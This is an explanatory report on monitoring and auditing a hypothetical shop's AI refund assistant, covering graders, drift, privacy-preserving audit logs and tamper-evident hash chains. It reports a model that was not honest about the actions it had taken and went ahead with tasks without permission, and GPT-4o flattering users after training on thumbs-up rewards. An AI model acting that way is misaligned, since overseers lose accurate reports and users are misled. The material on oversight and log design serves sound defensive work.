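Judging whether a refund follows the policy requires some understanding of the conversation, so companies often use an AI grader, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. About half used AI graders, but 74% relied mainly on people's judgment. Some teams sent cases that the grader scored with low confidence to experts, and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The survey is a rough guide, because many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks and the answers date from 2025.

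An ordinary grader scores only the material it receives and can't look for missing evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this limitation as central. If the shop's grader reads only the conversation, it will probably pass a polite, well-argued refund for a kettle that arrived 41 days ago. The shop could also give the grader the order record, or use one that can look up orders.

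Even a well-informed grader makes mistakes, so the shop has to calibrate it. People carefully decide a set of cases, and the shop counts how often the grader agrees with them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes two numbers from this comparison. At the shop, q1 would be the share of correct refunds that the grader passes, and q0 the share of wrong refunds that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct refunds, the grader passes a share r:

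r = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

The first part is the correct refunds that it rightly passes, and the second is the wrong ones that it misses. Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (r + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If the grader passes 95% of correct refunds and fails 80% of wrong ones, then on an ordinary day it fails 99 of the 1,980 correct refunds and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, or 115 in all. It passes the other 94.25%, and the formula corrects this raw score to the true share of correct refunds, 99%.

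After the faulty prompt edit, the grader would fail about 163 refunds a day. On most days chance moves this count by only about 20 either way, so the rise would be clear on the first evening. By then, a human reader checking 50 refunds would have found perhaps two wrong ones. A grader can reveal a change quickly even if its score is very inaccurate, as long as its mistakes stay the same.

It is much less reliable for estimating how many refunds are wrong. If the grader passed 94% of correct refunds but the shop believed it passed 95%, the formula would give an error rate of 2.3% instead of 1%. To measure that pass rate to within one percentage point, the shop would need people to check about 1,800 correct refunds. It would also need enough wrong refunds to estimate q0. Only one in 100 randomly sampled refunds would be wrong, so the shop would have to collect confirmed mistakes from the past.

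*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one calibration for different models. Suppose the shop switches to a model that gets 2% of refunds wrong instead of 1%, but explains its decisions more clearly, so the grader passes 97% of its correct refunds. The grader now passes about 95.5% of all refunds, up from 94.25%, which makes the worse model look better. The old calibration would put the new model's accuracy at 100.6%.

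In the paper's biology case study, several correction methods confidently picked the wrong model as the better one. The grader could barely distinguish right from wrong answers for one of the models. In such cases the denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes a grader's results also report q0 + q1 − 1, the size of the calibration set and a confidence interval. The shop should recalibrate whenever it changes the assistant's model or the grader's.

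### Drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes a system's past performance a poor guide to its current performance. The assistant can drift without any change to its code. After Christmas, many of the people asking for refunds did not place the order themselves. Fraudsters learn which stories work. Honest customers also adapt once they find that "cracked" gets a faster answer than "damaged". A participant in a NIST workshop used the term "interpretive drift" for cases where people change their behaviour because they use the system.

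The shop can detect a change in what customers write by comparing this month's messages with last month's, without knowing the right decision on any of them. Checking whether the assistant handles the new mixture well is harder, because people again have to work out the right decisions for some of the messages.

A threshold that would catch a sudden fault can also miss slow drift. If wrong refunds started at 20 a day and grew by 2% each week, each week would look much like the one before, but after a year there would be about 56 a day. The shop should compare each week with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous week.

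OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless case of this kind, in which its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

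A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often. This time OpenAI split the count by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. From this, the company traced the increase to how it had trained the model for that personality. It had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to answers in other styles.

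OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. The company had to add an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding product.

The habit never appeared as a sudden drop in a test score. OpenAI found the cause by counting words in real use and breaking down the count, which is a success for monitoring. But finding it still took months after the first count, and "goblin" is an unusually easy word to count. If the training had instead made the model slightly too ready to believe claims of damage, employees would have had no odd word to notice.

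### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The company had checked the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version.

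Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were not specifically testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good numbers, and it launched the update.

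User ratings were a poor check because OpenAI had also used them in training. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people start to optimise for it.

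OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) linked the reversal to complaints from users.

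Monitoring therefore caught within days a fault that the release tests had missed. This fault was probably easier to catch because users could see the gushing answers and post them online, whereas a customer who receives a refund she isn't owed has no reason to tell anyone.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even subtle changes. It would block a launch over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

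There is some evidence that OpenAI has kept that last promise. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it had become worse in two respects. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A refund assistant built on such a model might tell a customer that her money was on its way without having paid it. The shop could catch this by comparing every reply with the payment records. OpenAI found the problem before release, so the case is evidence about its testing, not its monitoring.

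### What monitoring misses

The shop's second premise is that people monitor the pipeline's behaviour. This premise is strong for failures that are frequent, that annoy customers or that somebody has already decided to measure, but much weaker for other failures.

Rare harms can continue for a long time before reviewers notice them. The leak of other customers' orders would affect 50 people a day, and an analyst who read 100 random conversations a day would need about a month to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

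Some harms go unreported because the user benefits, as with wrong refunds, and others because the user gives up. A customer with a valid claim who receives a confident refusal may assume that the policy rules it out. Workshop participants told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Instead of relying on surveys, the shop could pick 50 refused claims at random each week and have an employee decide them again from scratch. This would also cover claims that the reviewer at the refund desk never saw.

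Users may also report a harm without being able to show what is wrong. Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, described this difficulty in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and had the same trouble with the complaints of spring 2026. InfoQ (2026), citing Fortune, notes that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. It also quotes a user who said that people notice a drop in quality when working with the agent directly, but that in an automated workflow the damage may not appear until several tasks later.

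The refund assistant is closer to the automated workflow, because no employee watches it work. The bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning was live for 15 days. If the shop took that long to find and fix its faulty prompt edit, it would pay 900 extra wrong refunds, compared with 240 if it took about four days, as OpenAI did in responding to the GPT-4o update.

Properties that nobody measures are the hardest to monitor. NIST's participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. The shop measures reply times and refund totals, but not whether the assistant is curter with customers who write poor English or talks people into accepting a voucher. More dashboards won't reveal such problems, because someone has to think of a property before charting it. Staff could spend an hour a week reading random conversations without a checklist and noting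 anything that seems odd. OpenAI's expert testers did something similar before the GPT-4o launch, and theirs was the only check that hinted at the problem.

### Who can act on an alarm

One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Many companies may not have an answer. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that agent evaluation usually ends with a score, without anyone checking whether the score is trustworthy or anything ensuring that it leads to a change in the agent.

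Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only if she understands when to act and has the control to do so. At OpenAI, the testers who sensed a problem could not stop the launch, and the people with the authority to stop it trusted the numbers. At the shop, the analyst might see the grader's failures jump on Monday evening but need permission from an engineering manager on holiday until Thursday. The assistant would issue about 180 extra wrong refunds while she waited.

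The shop should decide in advance who may stop automatic refunds and who may restore them. The employee on duty should be able to send all refund claims to staff immediately, without asking permission or proving that there is a fault. A false alarm would do little harm, since an hour without automatic refunds makes about 83 customers wait. Restoring the service can require more evidence and a more senior person, such as the head of customer service. The employee also needs to know that her manager won't hold a reasonable false alarm against her, or she will hesitate for the same reasons as the reviewer with a queue to clear.

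Most of the day's refunds would still go out before anyone on duty had looked at a chart. The shop could measure its shutdown time by staging an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long the refunds take to stop.

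## What a metadata-only audit log records

Once the shop has stopped automatic refunds, someone has to find out which payments the fault affected. The analyst's charts show only totals, such as 100 kettle refunds on Monday. The audit log records the time, the account and the prompt version in use for each refund, but none of the conversation.

### Content, metadata and derived labels

The content of an interaction consists of the customer's messages, the assistant's replies, the text that the code retrieves and the arguments that the model passes to its tools. An argument is a value that a tool needs, such as an order number or an amount.

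Metadata is any other fact about the interaction. It includes the time, the account, the model version, the tools the model called and the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) that the model read and wrote.

A derived label is a short category that a person or program assigns to a message based on its content, and that the shop keeps after discarding the content. Suppose a customer writes at 14:02, "The kettle arrived cracked and I burned my hand." Her words are content, the time and length of the message are metadata, and "injury" is a derived label.

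One way to classify a log field is by whether filling it in requires understanding the text. A program can record the time, the model version and the token count without interpreting the message, but assigning a label such as "injury" requires interpretation. Most logs that companies call metadata-only contain a few such labels, so the term is slightly misleading.

Companies have four main reasons to leave content out:

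- **Privacy.** Customers tell a chat assistant things it never asked about. An auditor who is checking whether refunds stayed under the limit has no need to know that someone returned a pregnancy test.
- **Breach damage.** The shop's assistant handles about 18 million conversations a year. If the log held their text, a thief who copied it would have everything those customers wrote. Without the text, the thief has times, accounts and approximate amounts, which can still do harm but much less.
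- **Legal exposure.** In a lawsuit, a court can order the shop to hand over records it has, but not text it never kept. Data-protection law also attaches duties to any personal information the shop holds. However, the missing text might have shown that the assistant behaved properly.
- **Customers' confidentiality.** This matters most when the customers are businesses. A law firm's staff might type a client's secrets into an assistant, and the firm's contract may forbid the supplier to keep them.

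These benefits depend on whether the content is stored elsewhere. The shop might save each chat so the customer can reopen it, and the company that hosts the model might keep its own copy. A thief could then steal the text from either place.

### Audit logs and debugging telemetry

Telemetry is data that a running program sends out so that engineers can see how it is working and find out, for example, why replies are slow or why a tool keeps failing. They often keep only a sample, because one slow request looks much like another. They may also delete the data after a few weeks and change its fields whenever they need to.

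An audit log must let people check individual events, such as whether the assistant paid a particular customer on a particular day. It therefore needs a record of every refund, fields that keep the same meaning over time, and entries that are kept long enough for complaints to arrive. If the shop kept telemetry for one conversation in ten and treated it as an audit log, it would have no record of about 1,800 of the day's 2,000 refunds. Proving that a log is complete and unaltered requires further techniques.

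Telemetry is also where content is most likely to accumulate, since an engineer investigating a bad reply wants to see the prompt that led to it. A company can truthfully say that its audit log contains no messages while its debugging system stores all of them, so a business customer should ask about both.

### OpenTelemetry's fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for telemetry, so that tools from different companies can read each other's data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers AI models. A span is a record of one operation, such as a single call to a model. The document assigns each field a requirement level:

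| Field | Example | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | chat | Required |
| Model provider | openai | Required |
| Type of error | timeout | Required if the operation failed |
| Conversation identifier | a random string | Required when available |
| Model requested | gpt-4 | Required when available |
| Model that answered | gpt-4-0613 | Recommended |
| Input and output tokens | 100 and 180 | Recommended |
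| Finish reason | stop, or length | Recommended |
| Tool name | Flights | Recommended |
| Messages to and from the model | the full chat | Opt-in |
| System instructions | the full system prompt | Opt-in |
| Tool arguments and results | "location": "Paris" | Opt-in |
| Retrieval query and documents | the search text, document identifiers | Opt-in |

The two model fields can differ because a supplier may answer a request for "gpt-4" with whichever version it currently runs under that name. The finish reason records why the model stopped. "Stop" usually means it finished its answer, while "length" means it reached a limit, so the customer may have received an answer that was cut off mid-sentence.

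Software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, messages or outputs by default, but should let developers opt in. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts as long as developers could turn this off. The newer document explains the default by citing storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to users' data. Storage is a weak reason at the shop, and the other two are stronger. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, 50,000 conversations a day take up half a gigabyte, and an ordinary laptop could hold a year of them.

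OpenTelemetry also describes a middle option, in which the company stores the content in a separate system and puts only a reference to it in the span. It recommends this for live products that handle sensitive data, because the separate system can have its own access rules.

Turning off the opt-in fields may not remove all content, because the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes a free-text explanation of an evaluation score. If the shop's AI grader wrote "The assistant ignored the customer's burned hand" there, part of the conversation would be in the telemetry. The list has no field for the customer's account, the person who approved an action or whether a refund went through, so the shop would have to add all three for its audit log.

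The conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI infrastructure, OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026. In August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Some fields have already been renamed, such as "prompt tokens", which is now "input tokens". An analyst who searched the shop's records for only the old name would miss newer records, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

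### Microsoft's Copilot audit records

Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants in products such as Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee uses one, Microsoft automatically creates an audit record that the employer's administrators can search. The main fields are:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| User and time | The employee's account and when she used Copilot |
| Location | Her region and the application she was in, such as Word |
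| Agent and plugins | Names, identifiers and versions |
| Model | Name, version and provider |
| Messages | An identifier for each message, and whether it was a prompt or a response |
| Jailbreak flag | Whether the prompt was an attempt to get around the model's restrictions |
| Resources accessed | Each file's identifier, name, web address, type and sensitivity label, and what Copilot did with it |
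| Injection flag | Whether a file contained instructions meant to hijack the assistant |

The two flags are derived labels, since a program has to examine the prompt or the file to set them. The log also has a field for the size of each message, which Microsoft says is currently unused.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Microsoft also added to its documented list the injection flag and a field for whether Copilot's action on a file succeeded. The lack of an injection flag in an old record therefore doesn't mean the file was safe.

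CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a practitioner's guide, confirms that a record shows that a conversation took place and which files it touched, but not the wording. File names can still reveal a lot. One sample record in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* shows the user's email address, her IP address and when she used Copilot in Word, to the second. The record contains none of her conversation, but the document's web address includes the name "AboutElephants.docx". If the file had been called "Redundancies March.docx", the log would have revealed a company secret. Microsoft's formal schema marks the names and web addresses of accessed files as personal information.

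The text of the conversation still exists elsewhere. Microsoft's *audit log activities* directs administrators to a separate search tool if they want a user's prompt. Since May 2026, Microsoft has also let insider-risk analysts read prompts and responses linked to a warning sign, even when the product hides the user's name (Microsoft, 2026). An employer has good reasons to keep this text under separate permissions, but an employee who hears that the audit log "contains only metadata" might wrongly conclude that nobody can read what she typed.

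### A record for one refund

The shop needs some fields from each schema and a few of its own. Its record of the kettle refund might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | r-8f3k20 | Connects the record to the payment |
| Account identifier | a-51xq7 | Groups one customer's refunds without naming her |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:06 | Places the refund before or after other events |
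| Model version | the exact version that answered | Reveals changes by the supplier |
| Prompt version | 41 | Identifies the instructions in force |
| Code version | 212 | Identifies the refund tool and filter in force |
| Tool | refund | Records the kind of action |
| Amount band | £25–£50 | Gives the approximate size |
| Filter result | passed | Records what the output filter decided |
| Approver | none | Names the employee who approved the refund, if anyone did |
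| Outcome | paid | Separates payments from failed attempts |

The identifiers are random, so they reveal nothing by themselves. The payment provider has the exact amount, and an investigator with permission can use the request identifier to look it up. The amount band is a derived label, which the code computes from an argument the model passed to the refund tool.

The approver field is "none" for all 2,000 refunds the assistant pays each day. If a customer asks whether a person approved her refund, the shop can answer from this field.

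### Permitted fields and redaction

Some companies log whole messages and use a program to redact names, card numbers and other personal details. If the shop's customers included two such details in each conversation and the program removed 99% of them, 1,000 a day would still remain in the log. The program would also tend to miss sentences such as "I'm the only vet in the village", which identify someone without containing a name or number.

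With a permitted-field design, the shop decides in advance which fields a record may contain and which values each field may take. The logging code discards everything else. An engineer who forgets to permit a field loses some information, which is usually less harmful and easier to notice than exposing customers' data by forgetting a redaction rule.

Limiting the values matters as much as limiting the fields. If "outcome" could hold any text, a careless change might put the assistant's whole reply there. If the code accepts only three tools, six amount bands, three filter results and four outcomes, those four fields allow 216 combinations. That is fewer than the 256 values of a single byte, the space one typed letter takes up, so the fields have no room for a sentence.

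Apple uses this kind of design in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes two ways in which ordinary logging can capture users' data by accident. A new software version may add a routine log entry that includes user data, or a machine that distributes requests among servers may record thousands of requests in full while engineers troubleshoot. To prevent this, Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a server. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has also published the source code of the program that filters these logs, so outside researchers can check it for mistakes.

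Apple goes further than the shop could. Each request carries a single-use credential that isn't tied to a user, and another company's relay hides the device's internet address. Apple's staff have no special access to the data, even during an outage. This suits a service that summarises emails and has no reason to trace a request afterwards, but a shop that pays out money must be able to connect each payment to an account.

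A permitted list also has a drawback that may appear only months later. Suppose the shop discovers that its code has been filling in today's date when the delivery date is missing. If the log had no field for the source of the date, nobody could count how many old refunds relied on this fallback, and adding the field now would help only with future refunds.

### Borderline fields

Some fields look like metadata but can carry content:

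- **File names.** The name of a photograph that a customer uploads could be "burn-on-left-hand.jpg". The shop should log a random identifier and keep the name with the file.
- **Tool arguments.** The refund tool needs an order number and an amount, but it might also accept a reason, such as "customer's son cut himself on the lid". The log needs only the tool's name and the amount band.
- **Error messages.** A program that can't process some text often prints that text in its error message. OpenTelemetry instead asks for a short error type from a limited set, such as "timeout".
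- **Conversation titles.** Many chat products use a model to name each conversation after its first message. "Refund for blood pressure monitor" is a summary of content, and the log can do without it.
- **Labels such as "medical".** Even one word can be sensitive when it stands beside an account identifier.

The last case is the hardest because such labels are useful. The shop might want to know whether the assistant treats people who mention an illness worse than others. But labels are also much easier to search than text. A curious employee could list all such customers with a single query, instead of having to read through 50,000 raw conversations or write a careful search of them.

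The list would also contain many mistakes, like the alarms for leaked orders. If 1% of conversations mention a medical matter, a labelling program as accurate as that detector would get more than half of its "medical" labels wrong, and nobody can correct them once the shop has deleted the text. It would be safer to count medical conversations by outcome each week without attaching the label to any account.

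### Why a hash can expose short content

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, such as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards. Logging the hash of an order number instead of the number itself may therefore seem safe.

An attacker can recover hashed order numbers without reversing the hash function. If order numbers have eight digits, there are 100 million possible values, and the attacker can hash each one and look for matches in the log. At a billion hashes a second, this takes a tenth of a second and reveals every order number in the log.

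The shop could slow this attack by adding a salt, a random string that differs for each record, before it hashes the number. If the log stores each salt beside its hash, the attacker has to repeat the search for every record. Doing so for a year of refunds, or 730,000 records, would take about 20 hours, so the attack would still be practical.

Longer content is harder to guess from its hash but isn't necessarily safe. An attacker can't try every possible 30-word message, but can try "I want a refund" and a few million other common phrases. Someone who already suspects what a customer wrote can hash that exact text and check whether the hashes match.

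A keyed hash combines the text with a secret key. Without the key, an attacker who steals the log can't test guesses, even for an eight-digit number. This is a large improvement, but it has three limits:

- Anyone who obtains the key can carry out the same search in a tenth of a second. The shop therefore has to store the key apart from the log and restrict who can use it, including through any internal tool that computes hashes for staff.
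- Equal inputs still give equal hashes. If the shop hashed the reason for each refund and one hash appeared in 40% of records, anybody could guess that it stood for "damaged".
- Changing the key breaks the connection between old and new records. Destroying an old key protects old records even from the shop's own staff, but it also prevents an investigator from checking whether a particular order appears in them.

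A random identifier is usually better for an order number. The shop keeps a separate table that matches identifiers to orders, and a thief who has only the log can't calculate the order number from the identifier. A keyed hash is more useful when the shop deletes the content but may later need to check whether someone else's copy matches it.

### What metadata reveals about people

Even a log with no content can reveal private facts. Senator Feinstein defended the US government's collection of phone records by telling reporters that it was "just metadata" (Mutchler, 2014, *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata*). Such records show who called whom and when, but not what they said.

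In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University used volunteers' phone logs to test how much such records reveal. They looked up the businesses each person had called and mapped them. According to *Even basic phone logs can reveal deeply personal information, researchers find*, a press report reposted by Infowarrior, this identified the person's home city 57% of the time and came within 50 miles of the home nearly 90% of the time. A simple program could also infer who was in a relationship, and the partner was then easy to identify.

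Some of the patterns revealed more. Stanford CIS's *Researchers find metadata reveals personal information* quotes Mayer on a participant who had called local neurology groups, a specialty pharmacy, a service for managing rare conditions and a drug company's hotline for multiple sclerosis. Together these calls suggest a diagnosis, though no single call proves much. The researchers cautioned, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), that their dataset was small and unrepresentative. The dataset therefore shows that such inferences are possible, but not how often they would succeed across a population.

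A few approximate facts can also identify a person. *openPDS*, a paper on protecting personal metadata, cites research on the movements of millions of people, which found that four approximate places and times could identify someone.

The same thing could happen with the shop's log. Suppose an employee knows that his neighbour received a refund between two and three on a particular Thursday. If refunds are spread evenly over the day, about 83 fall in that hour, so he can't tell which is hers. But if he also knows the hour of one of her earlier refunds, he can look for an account identifier that appears in both hours. If each of the other 82 customers had two other refunds that year, the chance that any of them also appears in the second hour is only about 2%. The identifier he finds is therefore almost certainly hers, and he can use it to find all her other refunds.

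### What size and timing reveal about a conversation

Length can reveal information too. Chat services encrypt messages in transit, but someone watching the network can still see the size of each piece of data and when it arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained programs to tell the two apart.

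McDonald and Bar Or scored the programs on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations a program finds with how often its alarms are right. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored above 97%. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, a watcher could pick out up to a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms, also for 17 models. They warned that this projection went far beyond their test data and that real traffic might differ.

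Later work supports the same conclusion. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends this research to 60,000 interactions and 2,838 runs of multi-agent systems, but notes that laboratory results may not carry over directly to real networks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on tools that find unapproved AI agents on company computers, reports that an earlier attack inferred the topic of 53% of responses. It argues that such inference "comes uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at".

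None of these studies tested an audit log. Someone watching the network sees the size and timing of many small pieces of a reply, while a log usually has only the total. But McDonald and Bar Or cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which the total number of output tokens could reveal the language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. If a health assistant had one short standard answer for mild symptoms and a long one for serious symptoms, an exact token count in its log would show which answer each patient received.

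### Reducing what the log reveals

The shop can make its log less revealing, but each change also removes something an investigator might need:

| Change | What it protects | What it costs an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Round times to the hour | About 83 refunds share each time, instead of one or two | She can't tell which of two events in the same hour came first |
| Replace exact token counts with bands | Small differences in length no longer reveal which answer a customer received | She may not notice that a prompt has grown by 10% |
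| Change account identifiers every month | Nobody can follow one customer through the year | A person who makes a false claim each month looks like 12 customers |
| Delete records after 30 days | A thief gets about 60,000 refund records instead of 730,000 | She has nothing to examine when a customer complains after six weeks |
| Restrict who can read the log | Fewer employees can look up a neighbour | She may have to wait for permission while a fault continues |

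Other fields can make up for some of these losses. If a new prompt goes live at 14:20, rounded times can't show which refunds came before it, but the prompt version in each record can. A small team could hold the table that connects one month's account identifiers to the next, and use it only when they suspect fraud. But anyone who obtained both the table and the log could still follow a customer all year.

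Shorter retention helps because many inferences depend on patterns that build up over time. Mutchler similarly told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce the number of people caught in government searches of phone records. The right period depends on how late complaints arrive. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default. The shop could keep its refund records for the same period, then replace them with weekly counts for each prompt version and amount band. Those counts would still show a slow rise in refunds over several years, but the shop couldn't use them to tell a customer what happened to her claim.

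## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

Suppose a customer complains that her refund never arrived, and the shop finds an audit record with the outcome "paid". The shop can rely on this record only if it was correct when the code wrote it and nobody has edited it since. If the shop finds no record, it can conclude that the assistant paid nothing only if the log covers every refund.

A trustworthy log is complete (it records every event), accurate (each record was correct when written) and unaltered (nobody has changed or removed a record since). A company that advertises a "tamper-proof" log is promising only the last of these. Cryptography can provide strong evidence that a log is unaltered, but it can't show that the code recorded every event or recorded events correctly.

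### Hash chains

An administrator can usually edit an ordinary log as easily as any other file. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by storing a hash with each record that also depends on all the records before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is the hash function, h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record, and the first record uses an agreed starting value. In this example, with invented and shortened hashes, somebody changes the outcome in record 2 from "paid" to "refused":

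| Record | Original entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r-101, £25–£50, paid | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | r-102, £50–£100, paid | 4fa9 | e85d |
| 3 | r-103, under £25, paid | b203 | 19c6 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets e85d for record 2, but the log has 4fa9, so she knows something has changed. Her hash for record 3 also differs from the logged one, although nobody touched that record. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 would also break the chain.

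However, an administrator with full access can also replace the stored hashes. He writes e85d and 19c6 into the log, and the chain passes every check that relies on the log alone. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents' actions, acknowledges this limit. The auditor can detect the rewrite only if somebody outside the administrator's control has kept b203, the last hash of the original chain.

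### Who keeps the latest hash

The latest hash covers the whole history, so the shop has to send only that hash to an outsider. It is 64 characters long and contains no readable customer data.

The outsider must be independent of the shop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the company itself still requires people to trust the company. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several places to keep the hash. They think write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public log. A public blockchain is worth using when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. In their tests, using a blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one hash published for every 100 events. The shop could afford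 that, but its outside accountants could keep the hash more easily.

The shop also has to decide how often to send the hash. If it sends the hash only at midnight, an insider can rewrite any of that day's records until then. Sending it every hour limits the records an insider can alter to about 83 refunds at a time.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with an attacker who takes over the machine that writes the log. Their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the method. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. After using the key to authenticate an entry, the machine replaces it with a hash of that key and destroys the original. An attacker who breaks in at three o'clock finds only the current key and can't recover the earlier ones needed to forge entries from two o'clock.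 He can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion.

Schneier and Kelsey also note that no security measure can protect entries written after a break-in, because the attacker then controls what the machine records. Their method suits a company worried about break-ins, but it offers less to a customer who distrusts the company, which could have kept copies of the old keys. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, address the harder case in which whoever runs the log is untrusted from the beginning and must keep proving to auditors that they are behaving correctly.

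### Merkle trees

Suppose the log holds one record for each of the day's 50,000 conversations, and a customer wants proof that it includes hers. With a simple hash chain, the shop would have to give her a long run of other hashes to check. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

The shop hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains. With eight records, this takes three rounds of pairing. To prove that record 3 is included, the shop supplies the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The customer hashes her own record, combines it with these three in order, and checks that the result matches the root the outsider holds.

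Each extra round doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Fifteen rounds cover 32,768 records and 16 cover 65,536, so a proof for one of 50,000 records needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof from a tree of the whole year's 18 million conversations would need only 25 hashes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give a proof size of 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. The customer sees hashes but no one else's records.

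The best-known use of Merkle trees in logging is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental internet specification, defines both the proof of inclusion and a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's records unchanged. For 50,000 records, the consistency proof takes at most 17 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) uses the same kind of log to record the actions of AI agents.

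A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show a different one to each auditor. Laurie and colleagues concede that their specification doesn't prevent this. The auditors would have to compare the roots they received, or the shop would have to publish a single root where they can all see it.

If the shop routinely deletes refund records after 180 days, the oldest remaining record will depend on a hash that is no longer in the log. The shop can keep that hash as the new starting value, provided the outsider already has a copy. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree that lets a company prove it deleted only records that were due for deletion.

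### An intact chain of false records

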